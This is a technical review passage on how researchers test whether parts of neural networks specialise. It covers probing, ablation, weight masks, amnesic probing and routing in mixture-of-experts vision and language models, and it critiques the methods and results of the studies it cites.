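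Blauch and colleagues also looked at AlexNet, a 2012 network that sorts pictures into 1,000 categories and has one output unit for each. A classifier that read a single unit could separate two other categories about as well as it could separate the unit's own category from another. For instance, a unit for one breed of dog might respond a little to wolves and hardly at all to teapots, which would let the classifier tell wolves from teapots. The researchers acknowledge that this is a weaker model of a dedicated module, because the layers before that unit serve all 1,000 categories.

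Their argument depends on pictures of other things reaching the module. If a brain has an early face detector that blocks most images without faces, a region behind the detector would hold little information about shoes, and that little might come from shoes that look like faces.

### Why the result fits both kinds of system

In a specialised system, one module serves faces and others serve other things. In a distributed system, all the modules contribute to recognising every category. Decoding does not distinguish the two, because a specialised module can still respond differently to different things outside its specialty. For example, a module that measures the distance between eyes and the width of a jaw will still produce numbers when its input is a shoe, and they will probably differ from the numbers for a bottle. Training on faces alone does not reward the module for removing that difference.

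Bayes' rule shows how little the evidence then counts. The odds that a module is specialised should change by the factor

P(decodable | specialised) / P(decodable | distributed).

When decoding works in nearly all modules, specialised or not, success is weak evidence about whether a module is specialised. Suppose, as an invented example, that a classifier can tell shoes from bottles in 90% of specialised modules and 99% of modules in distributed systems. Success then multiplies the odds that a module is specialised by 0.90/0.99, or about 0.91, which hardly changes them. Failure multiplies them by 0.10/0.01, or 10, though a failure might come from a poor classifier.

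It is also hard to say which class a module serves because the researcher chooses the classes. In *Rethinking category-selectivity in human visual cortex*, Ritchie, Wardle and colleagues (2024) examined the average response of the face-selective region in three people to 720 kinds of object. Comparing nine face-related kinds with nine others showed the usual large difference in response. Across all 720, however, the responses formed one continuous, skewed distribution with no break between faces and everything else. They propose that the visual cortex is organised around what people need to do, such as interact or find a path, and that the same behaviour may draw on faces, bodies and objects. If so, "faces" would only approximately describe the region's function, even with good evidence that the region responds to them.

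### Removing what matters for faces

A test of whether a system uses a module for a class has to measure how much ablating the module harms the system's own answers. Béna and Goodman's ablation measure instead records the harm to a newly trained readout.

Haxby and colleagues acknowledged that their view, in which every part of this cortex contributes to every category, has trouble explaining why some patients with brain damage lose the ability to recognise faces. But the damage is usually large, and in 2001 nobody had shown that the loss came from damage to the small region that responds most to faces.

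Researchers can damage networks much more precisely. In *Brain-like functional specialization emerges spontaneously in deep neural networks*, Dobs and colleagues (2022) trained some image networks to recognise individual faces, others to name objects, and others to do both. They first tested the single-task networks and found that the features each had learned worked poorly for the other task.

A network that does both tasks may therefore benefit from keeping some of its features separate, though nothing in its design forces it to. To test whether one such network did so, Dobs and colleagues ranked its filters, the units that each detect one pattern across an image, by how much each task depended on them. When they removed the filters that ranked highest for faces, face recognition suffered far more than object recognition. Removing the highest-ranking object filters had the opposite effect.

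Some of this is expected, since the filters were chosen because they matter for faces. Their small effect on objects is more informative. If the network had used the same filters for everything, the two rankings would have agreed and both removals would have harmed both tasks. The same analysis also showed some separation for other kinds of object, to varying degrees.

The experiment shows that the network contains separable sets of filters for the two tasks, but not that these sets would match modules a researcher had defined in advance.

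### Masks that look for the weights behind a sub-task

In *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) searched for functions among individual weights. They argued that a neuron can do little more than carry signals for several functions, each of which reaches it through different weights. Probing or removing the neuron would then mix those functions.

Like Béna and Goodman, they used weight masks on a frozen network, but they penalised every weight that a mask kept instead of keeping a fixed share of the weights. A mask can only keep or remove a weight, so it cannot adjust the weight's size to build a function the network didn't have.

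If a mask does well on a sub-task, the weights it keeps are enough for that sub-task. To test whether the network needs them, Csordás and colleagues invert the mask, removing the weights it kept and restoring the ones it removed. This second test matters because a mask search can find working sub-networks even in random networks, so a mask may succeed on a sub-task that the intact network does in another way. Inverting the mask involves no new search, so the result is harder to attribute to searching.

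In one experiment, networks received four two-digit numbers, a, b, c and d, and had to output the last two digits of a + b and of c + d. Each sum had its own inputs and outputs. The next table gives the accuracy, averaged over ten runs, after removing the weights that the mask had kept for one of the sums. Guessing would be right 1% of the time.

| Weights removed | Feedforward: a + b | Feedforward: c + d | Recurrent: a + b | Recurrent: c + d |
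|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Those for a + b | 20% | 94% | 2% | 100% |
| Those for c + d | 92% | 21% | 99% | 2% |

In the feedforward network, removing the first set lowers accuracy by 80 points on a + b and 6 on c + d, while removing the second lowers it by 8 points on a + b and 79 on c + d. Béna and Goodman's formula, applied to drops in accuracy instead of accuracies, gives 0.73 for this network and 0.98 for the recurrent one. This evidence suggests that the networks use different weights for the two sums.

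The specialisation is by input position, as in a half that handles only the first digit. Both sets of weights perform the same operation, and one adder could in principle have served both sums. Csordás and colleagues regard this duplication as a failure to reuse what the network has learned. It also shows that parts can serve different inputs while computing the same thing.

The two tasks were less cleanly separated when they were different operations with shared inputs and outputs. In a network that could add or multiply, the two operations shared more weights near the inputs and outputs than in the middle. When the researchers kept only the weights for one operation, the feedforward version tended to perform that operation regardless of which one it was told to perform. The recurrent version tended to give invalid answers, which suggests that the two operations were more entangled in that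 version.

They also applied the method to image classifiers and report finding weights responsible for a single class. Removing these weights greatly reduced accuracy on that class. The classes that the network then confused with each other appeared to depend on similar features.

### Groups chosen without reference to the classes

Hod and colleagues obtained almost the opposite result for classes, probably because they chose what to remove differently. Their clustering algorithm grouped neurons by the strength of their connections or the correlations between their activations, without using the class labels. They then switched off each group and compared the harm with that from switching off 19 matching random groups.

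They recorded two things. One was the overall loss of accuracy. The other was the difference between the class that lost most and the class that lost least, which should be large if the group serves particular classes. They expressed each as

2x / (x + μ),

where x is the value for the group and μ is the average for random groups. A score of 1 means no difference from random groups. A group that does one and a half times the usual damage scores 1.2, and one that does two-thirds of it scores 0.8.

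For VGG-16, a classifier trained on ImageNet, the groups based on connections across the whole network averaged 1.21 for overall damage but 0.79 for the difference between classes. The network depended on these groups more than on random ones, but the damage was spread more evenly across classes. The groups showed significantly more class-specific damage than random groups in almost none of the networks tested.

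The difference between the most and least affected of 1,000 classes is noisy because it depends on the two extremes. But random groups are subject to the same noise, so noise can't easily explain why their damage was more uneven.

These results are compatible with those of Dobs's and Csordás's teams. A search for the parts that matter to a class may find them scattered through the network, while groups based on connections may each do something that many classes need, such as detecting curves. The tasks also differ. Telling faces apart and naming objects may need different features, whereas the classes in one ImageNet classifier share many features.

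### Where a signal comes from and where it goes

A probe depends on how inputs affect a unit, while ablation depends on how the unit affects the output. In *Clustering units in neural networks*, Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022) called these the upstream and downstream sides and tested whether they lead to the same modules.

Two neurons in a digit classifier can respond to the same feature but affect the output differently. For example, both might respond to closed loops, but one might raise the score for 8 while the other lowers the score for 1. Two neurons can also respond to different features, such as loops and crossing strokes, and both raise the score for 8.

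Lange and colleagues trained 270 small networks on MNIST and kept the 249 that reached at least 80% accuracy. For every pair of neurons in a layer, they measured similarity in several ways. One upstream measure was the covariance of the two neurons' activations over many pictures. One downstream measure was the size of

∂²L / ∂hᵢ∂hⱼ,

averaged over the pictures, where L is the network's error and hᵢ and hⱼ are the two activations. This is zero when the effect of slightly changing one activation does not depend on the other. They then sorted the neurons into groups that were as similar as possible inside and as different as possible from each other, and repeated this for eight measures in all.

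Upstream measures mostly agreed with each other about which neurons belonged together, as did downstream measures, but the two kinds agreed little with each other. Lange and colleagues had expected all eight measures to be broadly consistent. The disagreement was already present in random networks, and training reduced it slightly.

This result is direct evidence that grouping neurons by what they respond to need not produce the same groups as grouping them by what they do. However, the networks were very small and the task may have no modular solution, as the researchers acknowledge. The two groupings might match better in networks with a more obvious division of labour.

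### Erasing a property instead of a part

Switching off a module removes everything it contains, so the drop in performance can't show which piece of information the network needed. Elazar and colleagues (2021) proposed a more selective test in *Amnesic Probing*. They remove one property from the activations, preserve the rest as far as possible, and run the remaining layers on the edited activations.

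In the simplest case, a linear probe tells two classes apart with a single list of weights, w. If w has length 1 and a is the list of activations, the method replaces a with

a′ = a − (w · a)w.

If there are two neurons, with a = (5, 0) and w = (0.6, 0.8), the probe's total is 3 and a′ is (3.2, −2.4). The probe's total for a′ is 0.6 × 3.2 − 0.8 × 2.4 = 0, and it would be 0 for any other input after the same removal. Another linear probe might find the property in a different direction, so the researchers train a new probe, remove its direction too, and repeat until linear probes do no better than guessing.

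"Amnesic Probing" removed grammatical properties, such as parts of speech, from the internal representations of BERT, a language model that predicts missing words. An ordinary probe's accuracy in reading a property did not predict how much BERT's word predictions worsened when that property was removed. A property could therefore be easy to read but matter little to this task.

Removing many directions damages the activations whatever those directions represent, so Elazar and colleagues also removed the same number of random directions for comparison. Erasing what a linear probe can read may also leave the property in a form that later layers can still use. Belrose and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, replaced the repeated steps with a formula that removes all linearly readable information about a property while changing the activations as little as possible. This reduces the damage, but later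 layers may still be able to use the property in a form that a linear probe can't read.

The same approach could be applied to the digit network. If a probe can read the second digit from the left half, the network may be using that information, or the information may have leaked across without being used. The test should erase only the differences among odd digits and the differences among even ones, because erasing the second digit entirely would also erase its parity, which the left half needs even in the tidy solution. This takes at least eight directions out of 25, so a comparison with erasing random directions would be essential. If the network still answered as well as before, it was probably not using the extra information.

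### What ablation can get wrong

Removing a useful module may do no harm if another module does the same job. If two modules each recognise dogs well enough on their own, switching off either one may change nothing, while switching off both reduces the network's accuracy on dogs to chance. Testing one module at a time would wrongly suggest that neither serves dogs. Testing every combination soon becomes impractical, since even eight modules have 255 combinations, including 28 pairs.

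Some common training methods, such as dropout, make this more likely. Dropout switches off random neurons during training so that the network doesn't depend too heavily on any of them. Lange and colleagues found that it made neurons within a group behave like near-copies, perhaps so that one could replace another. Hod and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 networks with dropout, so some of the groups that seemed unimportant there may have had substitutes.

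Removing a module can also change how the rest of the network behaves. McGrath and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, removed single attention layers from language models and found that a later layer often partly compensated by changing its output. This happened without any change to the weights, even in models trained without dropout. The drop in performance therefore understated the removed layer's contribution.

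Harm from an ablation can be misleading too, because most ablations set activations to zero, which may be a value that the next layer never received in training. Suppose a neuron's output always lies between 0.8 and 1.0, and the next layer subtracts 0.9 before using it. Real inputs then give results between -0.1 and 0.1, but zeroing the neuron gives -0.9, nine times as far from zero as any real input could produce. The next layer may then fail on every class, including those for which the neuron carried no information.

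Replacing the activation with its average of 0.9 removes the information without causing the shift. With many neurons, even a set of averages may be a combination that never occurs naturally. A researcher can avoid such combinations within the module by replacing its activations with those from another, randomly chosen input. But the module may then supply false information, such as signs of a cat in a picture of a truck, which can do more harm than supplying none.

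Even a well-designed ablation needs a comparison between classes. If the network barely recognises dogs but recognises trucks easily, almost any damage will lower its accuracy more on dogs than on trucks. As with probes, the evidence for specialisation is an interaction between module and class. Removing the module has to lower accuracy more on dogs than on trucks, and by a wider margin than removing other modules does.

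The next table combines the two tests for one module and one class. "Harmful" means removing the module harms that class more than we would expect from the other classes and modules.

| | Harmful to remove | Not harmful to remove |
|---|---|---|
| **Class decodable** | The module contains information about the class, and the network relies on the module for it. This is the best evidence of the four, but the network may need something else in the module. Erasing only the class information would test this. | The module contains information about the class, but there is no evidence that the network uses it. Another module may hold a copy, or later layers may make up for the loss, so the module could still serve the class. |
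| **Class not decodable** | The network seems to need the module for the class. The information may be in a form the probe cannot read, the module may support other modules that recognise the class, or the unfamiliar activations may have caused the harm. | There is no evidence that the module serves the class. This is not proof that it doesn't, because a weak probe and a substitute module could together produce the same result. |

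## Do the experts in mixture-of-experts models specialise by type of input?

Routers do send different types of input to different experts, but this doesn't show what the experts contain or what the network uses them for. When Tangtartharakul and Storrs trained the same probes on every expert in a vision network, they got very similar results from experts that received very different images. There is less evidence from removing experts, and it is mixed.

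In a mixture-of-experts layer, the router gives each of the parallel experts a score for the input x, keeps the few with the highest scores and turns those scores into weights. Only these experts run, and the layer's output is the weighted sum

y = Σ gᵢ Eᵢ(x),

where Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i and gᵢ is its weight. Engineers use this design mainly to save computation, because a model can then have far more weights than it uses on any one input. Training usually includes an extra term that discourages the router from sending everything to the same experts. In a language model, the input is a token (a word or part of a word), and the router in each layer makes a new choice for every token.

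### Three ways to measure an expert's role

Researchers can record which inputs an expert receives, train probes on its output, or remove it and measure what the network can no longer do. According to Tangtartharakul and Storrs, almost all studies of experts have relied on the first method.

Routing limits what the network can use an expert for. An expert that never receives trucks can't affect how its layer processes them. But an expert that receives mostly animals might represent them all in nearly the same way, or it might tell vehicles apart just as well as it does animals. Removing it might do no harm if another expert processes the same animals equally well.

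A researcher also has to choose which inputs to use when probing an expert. Bypassing the router and sending every image through every expert lets the researcher train all the probes on the same examples, but some of these are images that a given expert would not normally receive. The researcher can avoid this by probing each expert only on the images that the router sends it, but each probe is then trained on a different set of examples, which the router has already sorted.

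One could also record the expert's contribution to every image, counting it as zero when the router doesn't send the image to that expert. The probe can then use the routing to classify images. If an expert receives 90% of dogs and 10% of trucks, a probe based only on whether the output is zero can distinguish dogs from trucks with 90% accuracy.

### Routing and response in a vision network

Tangtartharakul and Storrs built networks with 4, 8 or 16 experts. Each image passes through three shared blocks of layers, and the router then chooses two experts. Each expert has two further blocks and a readout that outputs a list of numbers (128 in the four-expert network). The experts are narrower in networks that have more of them, so that every network has about 46 million weights.

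They trained these networks on STL10, using 100,000 small, unlabelled photographs. The training objective rewarded similar outputs for two altered versions of the same photograph (with different crops or colours, for example) and different outputs for different photographs. The objective did not use categories, so any specialisation by category would be emergent.

In a test on 8,000 labelled images from ten categories, individual experts received mainly images of animate things or mainly images of inanimate things. The images with the highest router scores for an expert often came from a single category, such as trucks or birds. Routing was also fairly consistent across altered versions of the same photograph. With four experts, two versions went to the same pair of experts 79% of the time, compared with 17% by chance. With 16 experts, they did so 45% of the time, compared with 0.8% by chance.

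Tangtartharakul and Storrs then bypassed the router, sent every image through every expert and measured the size of each response as the square root of the sum of the squared readout values. They used images from STL10 and from THINGS, a set of about 26,000 photographs of 1,854 kinds of object. One expert seemed to specialise in deer when tested on STL10. On THINGS, it responded most to grainy images with a lot of fine detail, and the deer photographs were also grainy and detailed.

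To describe these preferences more systematically, they used 66 properties of objects, such as "animal-related" and "metallic", which earlier researchers had derived from about 4.7 million trials in which people picked the odd one out of three objects. They fitted one regression to predict the router's score for an expert from these properties, and another to predict the size of the expert's response. The table gives the three strongest properties for each expert in a four-expert network and the share of the variation that each regression explained.

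| Expert | Router's score | Explained | Size of response | Explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Furnishings, electronics, metallic | 48% | Electronics, black, transport | 14% |
| 1 | Animals, powdery or earthy, food | 53% | Fine-grained pattern, repetitive or spiky, animals | 13% |
| 2 | Furnishings, transport, electronics | 54% | Transport, long or thin, electronics | 20% |
| 3 | Animals, food, body parts | 42% | Animals, body parts, flying or sky | 14% |

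They also found no linear relationship between an expert's router scores and the size of its responses, and concluded that what the router sends to an expert is not what the expert encodes most strongly.

The evidence that experts receive one type of input but respond most to another is clearest for expert 1, which receives animals but responds most to fine patterns. For experts 2 and 3, two of the three properties most strongly linked to which inputs they receive are also among the three most strongly linked to response size. The properties explain at most a fifth of the variation in response size, so they give only a rough description of what each expert responds to.

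A larger response also doesn't necessarily carry more information. If a readout had only two numbers, the responses (3, 4) and (5, 0) would both have size 5, but a linear probe could easily tell them apart. Size does affect the network's output, because the network adds the outputs of the two chosen experts and the larger one has more influence on the sum. But many of the measured responses were to images that the router would have sent to other experts, and these responses have no influence. The safer conclusion is that the images an expert receives can differ from those that produce its largest responses.

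### Probes found similar experts

Tangtartharakul and Storrs tested more directly what each expert contains, using a probe on its readout for every pair of categories. They used the ten STL10 categories and 27 broader ones in THINGS.

Every expert could separate animate from inanimate categories and, less accurately, categories within each group, such as two kinds of animal. The pattern of accuracies was very similar across experts. Tangtartharakul and Storrs published the accuracies as coloured grids and did not calculate an interaction between expert and category, but any interaction was evidently small. An expert that received mainly animals did not seem to contain much more information about animal categories than the others did.

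This may be because the three shared blocks had already made the categories easy to separate. Probing experts with random weights, attached to the same trained blocks, would test this. The training objective could also have made the experts alike, because features that help tell animal photographs apart may work for vehicles too, as VGG-Face's layer for telling people apart could be used to identify other objects.

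Tangtartharakul and Storrs found a stable difference when they grouped experts from separately trained networks by the distances between their responses. Two groups fitted best, one responding most to animate, organic and irregularly textured things and the other mostly to artificial, geometric ones. The same split dominated with 8 and 16 experts. These distances depend on the size of the responses, so two experts could belong to different groups and still separate the same categories equally well.

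The networks were small, and Tangtartharakul and Storrs acknowledge that other training objectives might produce different specialisation. They also point out that adding experts to a commercial model usually increases its total number of weights, whereas they had to make each expert smaller as they added more.

### A loss that rewards informative routing

Rossigneux and Haroun's method, Sparse Competitive Modules, divides a layer of 512 neurons into modules, usually four, and has no separate router. Instead, for each picture, the network measures the size of every module's activations, keeps the module with the largest activations and sets the others to zero.

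During training, they convert the four sizes into probabilities, q(x), and add two entropy terms to the loss. Minimising the average entropy of q(x) for single pictures encourages a confident choice of module. Maximising the entropy of q̄, the average of these probabilities over a batch of pictures, encourages the network to use all the modules equally. Together they give

L_route = average of H(q(x)) − H(q̄).

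With four modules, the two terms work as follows, in nats.

| Routing | Average H(q(x)) | H(q̄) | L_route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every picture goes to the same module | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Every picture is undecided, with a probability of 0.25 for each module | 1.39 | 1.39 | 0 |
| Each picture goes to one module, and all four are used equally | 0 | 1.39 | −1.39 |

The choice of module is informative about the picture only in the last arrangement. L_route is the negative of the mutual information between the picture and a module drawn at random with the probabilities in q(x), so minimising the loss maximises this information.

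The information bottleneck, by contrast, penalises information about the input. L_route also has no term for how much the chosen module keeps about the picture, so a module could copy every detail without increasing the loss. Hihn and Braun penalised their selector for the information its choice of expert carried about the input, which is the same quantity that L_route rewards.

L_route also doesn't specifically reward information about the class. Sending the darkest quarter of the pictures to one module, the next darkest quarter to another and so on would also bring it down to −1.39. Any link between modules and classes must come from the features the network already uses and from the ordinary classification loss, which does use labels.

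Rossigneux and Haroun tested the method on ImageNet-100, a set of photographs in 100 categories. They applied it to fc2, the middle of three fully connected layers near the end of the network. The mutual information between category and chosen module was 0.649 nats, compared with 0.036 in an ordinary network with the same layer divided into four blocks. Accuracy was 57.84%, compared with 58.77% in the ordinary network. On CIFAR-100, the mutual information was 0.493 nats, compared with 0.114 in the ordinary network, and accuracy was about the same.

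The choice of module in fc2 therefore carried almost half of the maximum 1.39 nats. The comparison with 0.036 for the ordinary network is uneven, because that network's blocks were arbitrary divisions and nothing in its training made the strongest block informative. A network with a learned router and the same four modules reached 0.50 nats at 57.60% accuracy. By that standard, the new method's specialisation was not unusually strong, although it did better than the learned router with 8 and 16 modules.

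The choice of module followed meaningful groups of categories, with categories from the same broad group sharing a module about three times as often as chance would predict. Rossigneux and Haroun also compared separate networks with four and eight modules, to see whether the eight modules subdivided the groups formed by the four. Of the pairs of categories that shared a module in the four-module network, 28% also shared one in the eight-module network. Random assignment would have kept 14% of the pairs together, and splitting each of the four groups in two would have kept about 48%.

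Experts can divide inputs usefully without following the researcher's categories. Nikolic, Oguz and Psaltis (2025), in *Exploring Expert Specialization through Unsupervised Training in Sparse Mixture of Experts*, trained networks to compress and reconstruct sketches of faces, eyes, cats, snowflakes and pencils. They too rewarded confident choices and balanced use of the experts. Learned routing with seven experts gave an error of about 15.7, compared with 16.6 when they trained the router to send each of the five categories to its own expert. The extra experts may explain part of this, but learned routing also did better with most other numbers of experts. They suggest that experts benefit from dividing a category into styles, such as cats drawn as a face only and cats drawn with a body.

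### Removing the modules

Rossigneux and Haroun also tested whether the network needed each module for the categories it was associated with. They assigned each category to the module that the network chose most often for it. They then removed one module at a time and compared how much accuracy fell on that module's categories with how much it fell on all the others. For this test, they applied their method to both fc2 and the next layer, fc3. The "clustered" network's training encouraged connections to stay within predefined blocks, a form of structural modularity.

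| Layer | Network | Own categories: points lost | Other categories: points lost | Gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| fc2 | Sparse Competitive Modules | 22.38 | 11.39 | 10.99 | 2.0 |
| fc2 | Ordinary | 32.22 | 21.64 | 10.58 | 1.5 |
| fc2 | Clustered | 37.40 | 15.50 | 21.90 | 2.4 |
| fc3 | Sparse Competitive Modules | 27.32 | 9.17 | 18.15 | 3.0 |
| fc3 | Ordinary | 19.90 | 13.13 | 6.77 | 1.5 |
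| fc3 | Clustered | 24.48 | 10.59 | 13.89 | 2.3 |

In fc2, the gap was almost the same with the routing loss as without it. The difference of 0.4 points means very little, because each row describes one trained network and the gaps for the four competing modules ranged from 5.6 to 15.4 points. Yet routing was much more informative about the category with the routing loss. For the same settings and random start, Rossigneux and Haroun report mutual information of 0.615 nats in fc2, compared with 0.049 in the ordinary network.

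The ordinary network probably has a gap because of how the test assigns categories to modules. A block that responds most strongly to dogs is likely to contribute a lot to the network's answers about dogs, even if its boundaries are arbitrary. Removing it should hurt performance on dogs more than on most other categories. A positive gap therefore doesn't prove that a training method made the modules specialise.

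The evidence is better in fc3, where the gap was 18.15 points, compared with 6.77 in the ordinary network. But the mutual information in fc3 was only 0.307 nats, half as much as in fc2, so of the two layers, the one with the more informative routing had the smaller gap.

The method looks better if we compare ratios instead of differences. In fc2, removing a competing module did about twice as much damage to its own categories as to the others, compared with 1.5 times as much in the ordinary network. Removing any block from the ordinary network did more damage overall, because all its blocks contribute to every picture.

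Even so, strict routing should have produced a much larger gap between a module's own categories and the others. Suppose 78% of each category's pictures go to its own module and the rest are split equally among the other three, which gives mutual information of about 0.62 nats. If the network failed on every picture whose module was missing, removing a module would lower accuracy by about 46 points on its own categories and 4 on the others. In fc2, the actual drops were 22 and 11 points.

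Overlap between the modules may explain some of the difference. In most of Rossigneux and Haroun's experiments, neighbouring modules share neurons, so removing one could also harm the network's performance on pictures it sends to the neighbouring module. The losses also depend on whether another module processes a picture when its usual module is missing, which Rossigneux and Haroun do not specify.

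The clustered network had the largest gap in fc2, but one of its modules was the most frequent choice for 69 of the 100 categories. In fc3, one module was the most frequent choice for 86. The table therefore compares groups of very unequal size in that network, whereas the competing modules were each the most frequent choice for between 23 and 28 categories.

Adding modules can be as harmful as removing them. When Rossigneux and Haroun switched on all the modules in both layers of a network trained to use one at a time, its accuracy fell from 59.4% to 36.2%. The later layers had never received the modules' combined output during training, so the drop is weak evidence of what any one module does.

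### Routing in models that process images and text

Larger models also route by type of input. *Harnessing Domain Specialists in Multimodal Mixture-of-Experts for Efficient Adaptation* (Marsili, Kang and colleagues, 2026) studied three models that process both images and text. In one of them, Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, text made up less than 5% of the input for 462 experts and 60–65% for another large group. Few experts received an even mix of images and text.

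When a model processed images of 200 kinds of object, it tended to use overlapping sets of experts for related kinds, even those that look different, such as jellyfish and sea slugs. However, the correlation between distance in meaning and overlap in experts was only −0.38, so relatedness accounted for about 14% of the variation in overlap.

Marsili and colleagues also looked for specialists without using any example inputs. A router scores an expert by comparing the input with a list of weights for that expert. They used the model's output layer to convert each list into words, then selected experts whose top words mostly concerned medicine, mathematics or satellite images. Routers mostly sent inputs from each domain to the experts with matching words, though this pattern was weaker for mathematical text.

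Marsili and colleagues then trained only the selected experts further on each domain. This changed only 22–47% of the weights, yet the models did at least as well as after full retraining. The result suggests that the selected experts are useful places to store new knowledge about a domain. Showing that specialisation explains the result requires a comparison with training the same number of randomly chosen experts.

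### Describing an expert in a sentence

Researchers disagree about whether experts in language models specialise in broad subjects, such as biology, or in surface features, such as punctuation. Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) argue in *The Expert Strikes Back* that experts specialise in narrower tasks than either view suggests, such as closing brackets in LaTeX typesetting code.

They trained probes mainly to compare experts with the ordinary "dense" layers of other language models, in which every neuron runs on every token. They tested 12 models on 58 concepts, including parts of speech and features of computer code. For each concept, they picked the k neurons (with k from 1 to 64) whose average activation differed most between tokens with the concept and tokens without it, then trained a linear probe on those neurons alone.

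In mixture-of-experts models, a probe often needed only one neuron to score nearly perfectly. Probes of dense models usually needed more, and the difference was greater for mixture-of-experts models that use a smaller share of their experts at a time. Herbst and colleagues conclude that sparse routing encourages neurons to respond to a single concept.

The selection of experts may exaggerate this difference, because taking the best of many scores from small tests favours experts that scored well by chance. For each concept, Herbst and colleagues report the best expert in the best layer. OLMoE, one of their models, has 1,024 candidates (16 layers of 64 experts), while a dense model has only one per layer. The researchers also probed each expert using only the tokens that the router had sent to it. OLMoE uses eight experts per token, so an average expert would receive about 625 of the 5,000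 tokens for a concept, leaving about 156 for testing.

The main text describes balancing the tokens before this filtering but not after it, which matters because routing can change the balance. If 90% of the tokens that reach an expert have the concept, a probe that always answers "yes" gets an F1 score of 0.95. (F1 combines the share of the probe's "yes" answers that are right with the share of true cases it finds, and 1 is perfect.)

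These probes show that a concept is easy to read from at least one expert, but not that the other experts lack it, so they can't establish that any expert is specialised relative to the others.

Herbst and colleagues then studied whole experts. They measured an expert's contribution to each token as the size of its output multiplied by its routing weight, because an expert can receive a token and add almost nothing. They gave a language model 20 passages in which an expert had contributed most, along with words that its output made more likely, and asked it to describe the expert in one sentence. To test each description, they had the model use it in a separate run to distinguish passages in which that expert was active from passages in which other experts were. Most descriptions had an F1 score above 0.8.

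Researchers wrote new prompts for 30 experts in OLMoE to test whether the experts affected the output as described. For an expert that completes common phrases, for example, a prompt might set up "the elephant in the room", and the researchers would measure how much the expert raised the score for "room". The experts were consistently active on their own prompts but inactive on 80% of prompts written for other experts.

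This shows that the descriptions predict routing well. The 80% is unremarkable by itself, since OLMoE leaves out 56 of its 64 experts (87.5%) for every token. Herbst and colleagues also report that most of the experts were among the top eight contributors to the intended word, but only eight experts run, so any active expert with a positive contribution will be in the top eight. Some experts were the single largest contributor, which is better evidence. Even then, the method calculates an expert's direct contribution to the word's score without testing whether the model still produces the word when the expert is removed.

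Their evidence that the experts' jobs are narrow has a similar weakness. They sorted the vocabulary into between 10 and 5,000 groups and measured how far each expert's mix of groups differed from the average for its layer. In late layers, the words that experts promoted differed much more from the average when the groups were small. Some of this increase is unavoidable, because splitting groups can only raise the measure or leave it unchanged. The descriptions of individual experts are more convincing evidence of narrow jobs than this increase.

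### Experts or neurons?

Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, argue that neurons are a better unit than experts for studying specialisation by subject. Their main analysis doesn't use probes. It scores the importance of each neuron for a set of texts as

I = √(Σ (p a)²) × ‖w‖,

where the sum runs over all tokens, p is the routing weight of the neuron's expert, a is the neuron's activation and ‖w‖ is the size of its outgoing weights. A neuron scores highly if it makes large contributions to the layer's output.

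Researchers tested six language models on nine groups of texts, which covered chat, mathematics, medicine, Chinese and computer code. For each group and layer, they selected the most important 6.25% of neurons. Two separate samples from the same group shared 58–74% of these neurons, while samples from different groups shared 15–24%. Two random selections would share about 6%.

The selected neurons were concentrated in a minority of experts, so routing alone could explain some of this pattern. If it explained all of it, the neurons within an expert would rank in the same order for every subject, and only the number selected from each expert would differ. Zhou and colleagues calculated how much overlap between subjects this would produce. The predicted overlap was 22–54%, depending on the model and the share of neurons selected, but the actual overlap was only 8–31%. The models therefore rely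 on different neurons for different subjects even within the same expert, and describing the expert as a whole would leave out these differences.

Experts still matter in Zhou and colleagues' account. For each subject, they identified the experts that held an unusually large share of the neurons selected for that subject alone. These experts made up 13–23% of the total but held 66–83% of such neurons. On new texts, their share of the routing was 4 to 26 percentage points higher for their own subject than for others. Some agreement with routing is built in, because p is part of the importance score. Correcting for how often each expert was active weakened the relationship but did not eliminate it.

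Zhou and colleagues removed the least important neurons across all experts and compared the result with REAP, an existing pruning method that removes whole experts. The table gives average scores on 11 tests. One of the two neuron-based versions adds up each neuron's importance across subjects, and the other keeps neurons that are important to any one subject.

| Model and share kept | Original | Whole experts (REAP) | Neurons, summed importance | Neurons, any subject |
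|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7-Flash, 75% | 74.70 | 68.99 | 67.86 | 71.90 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, 50% | 78.45 | 60.77 | 52.66 | 40.18 |

One neuron-based version did best on GLM-4.7-Flash, but removing whole experts worked much better on Qwen3, so neither approach is consistently better. The methods also use different rules for deciding what is important, which means these scores don't isolate the effect of targeting neurons rather than whole experts.

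Another of their pruning experiments is closer to a test of specialisation. They made two versions of Qwen3, each with half of its neurons removed, using different texts to decide which neurons to keep. The version based on texts from 11 domains scored 4.0 on a set of short programming problems. The version based on only the five domains in which a model has to write out its answers, including computer code, scored 66.8. Both versions kept the same number of neurons, so the difference is good evidence that the model needs particular neurons for programming. It does not show that those neurons serve programming alone or that they make up whole experts.
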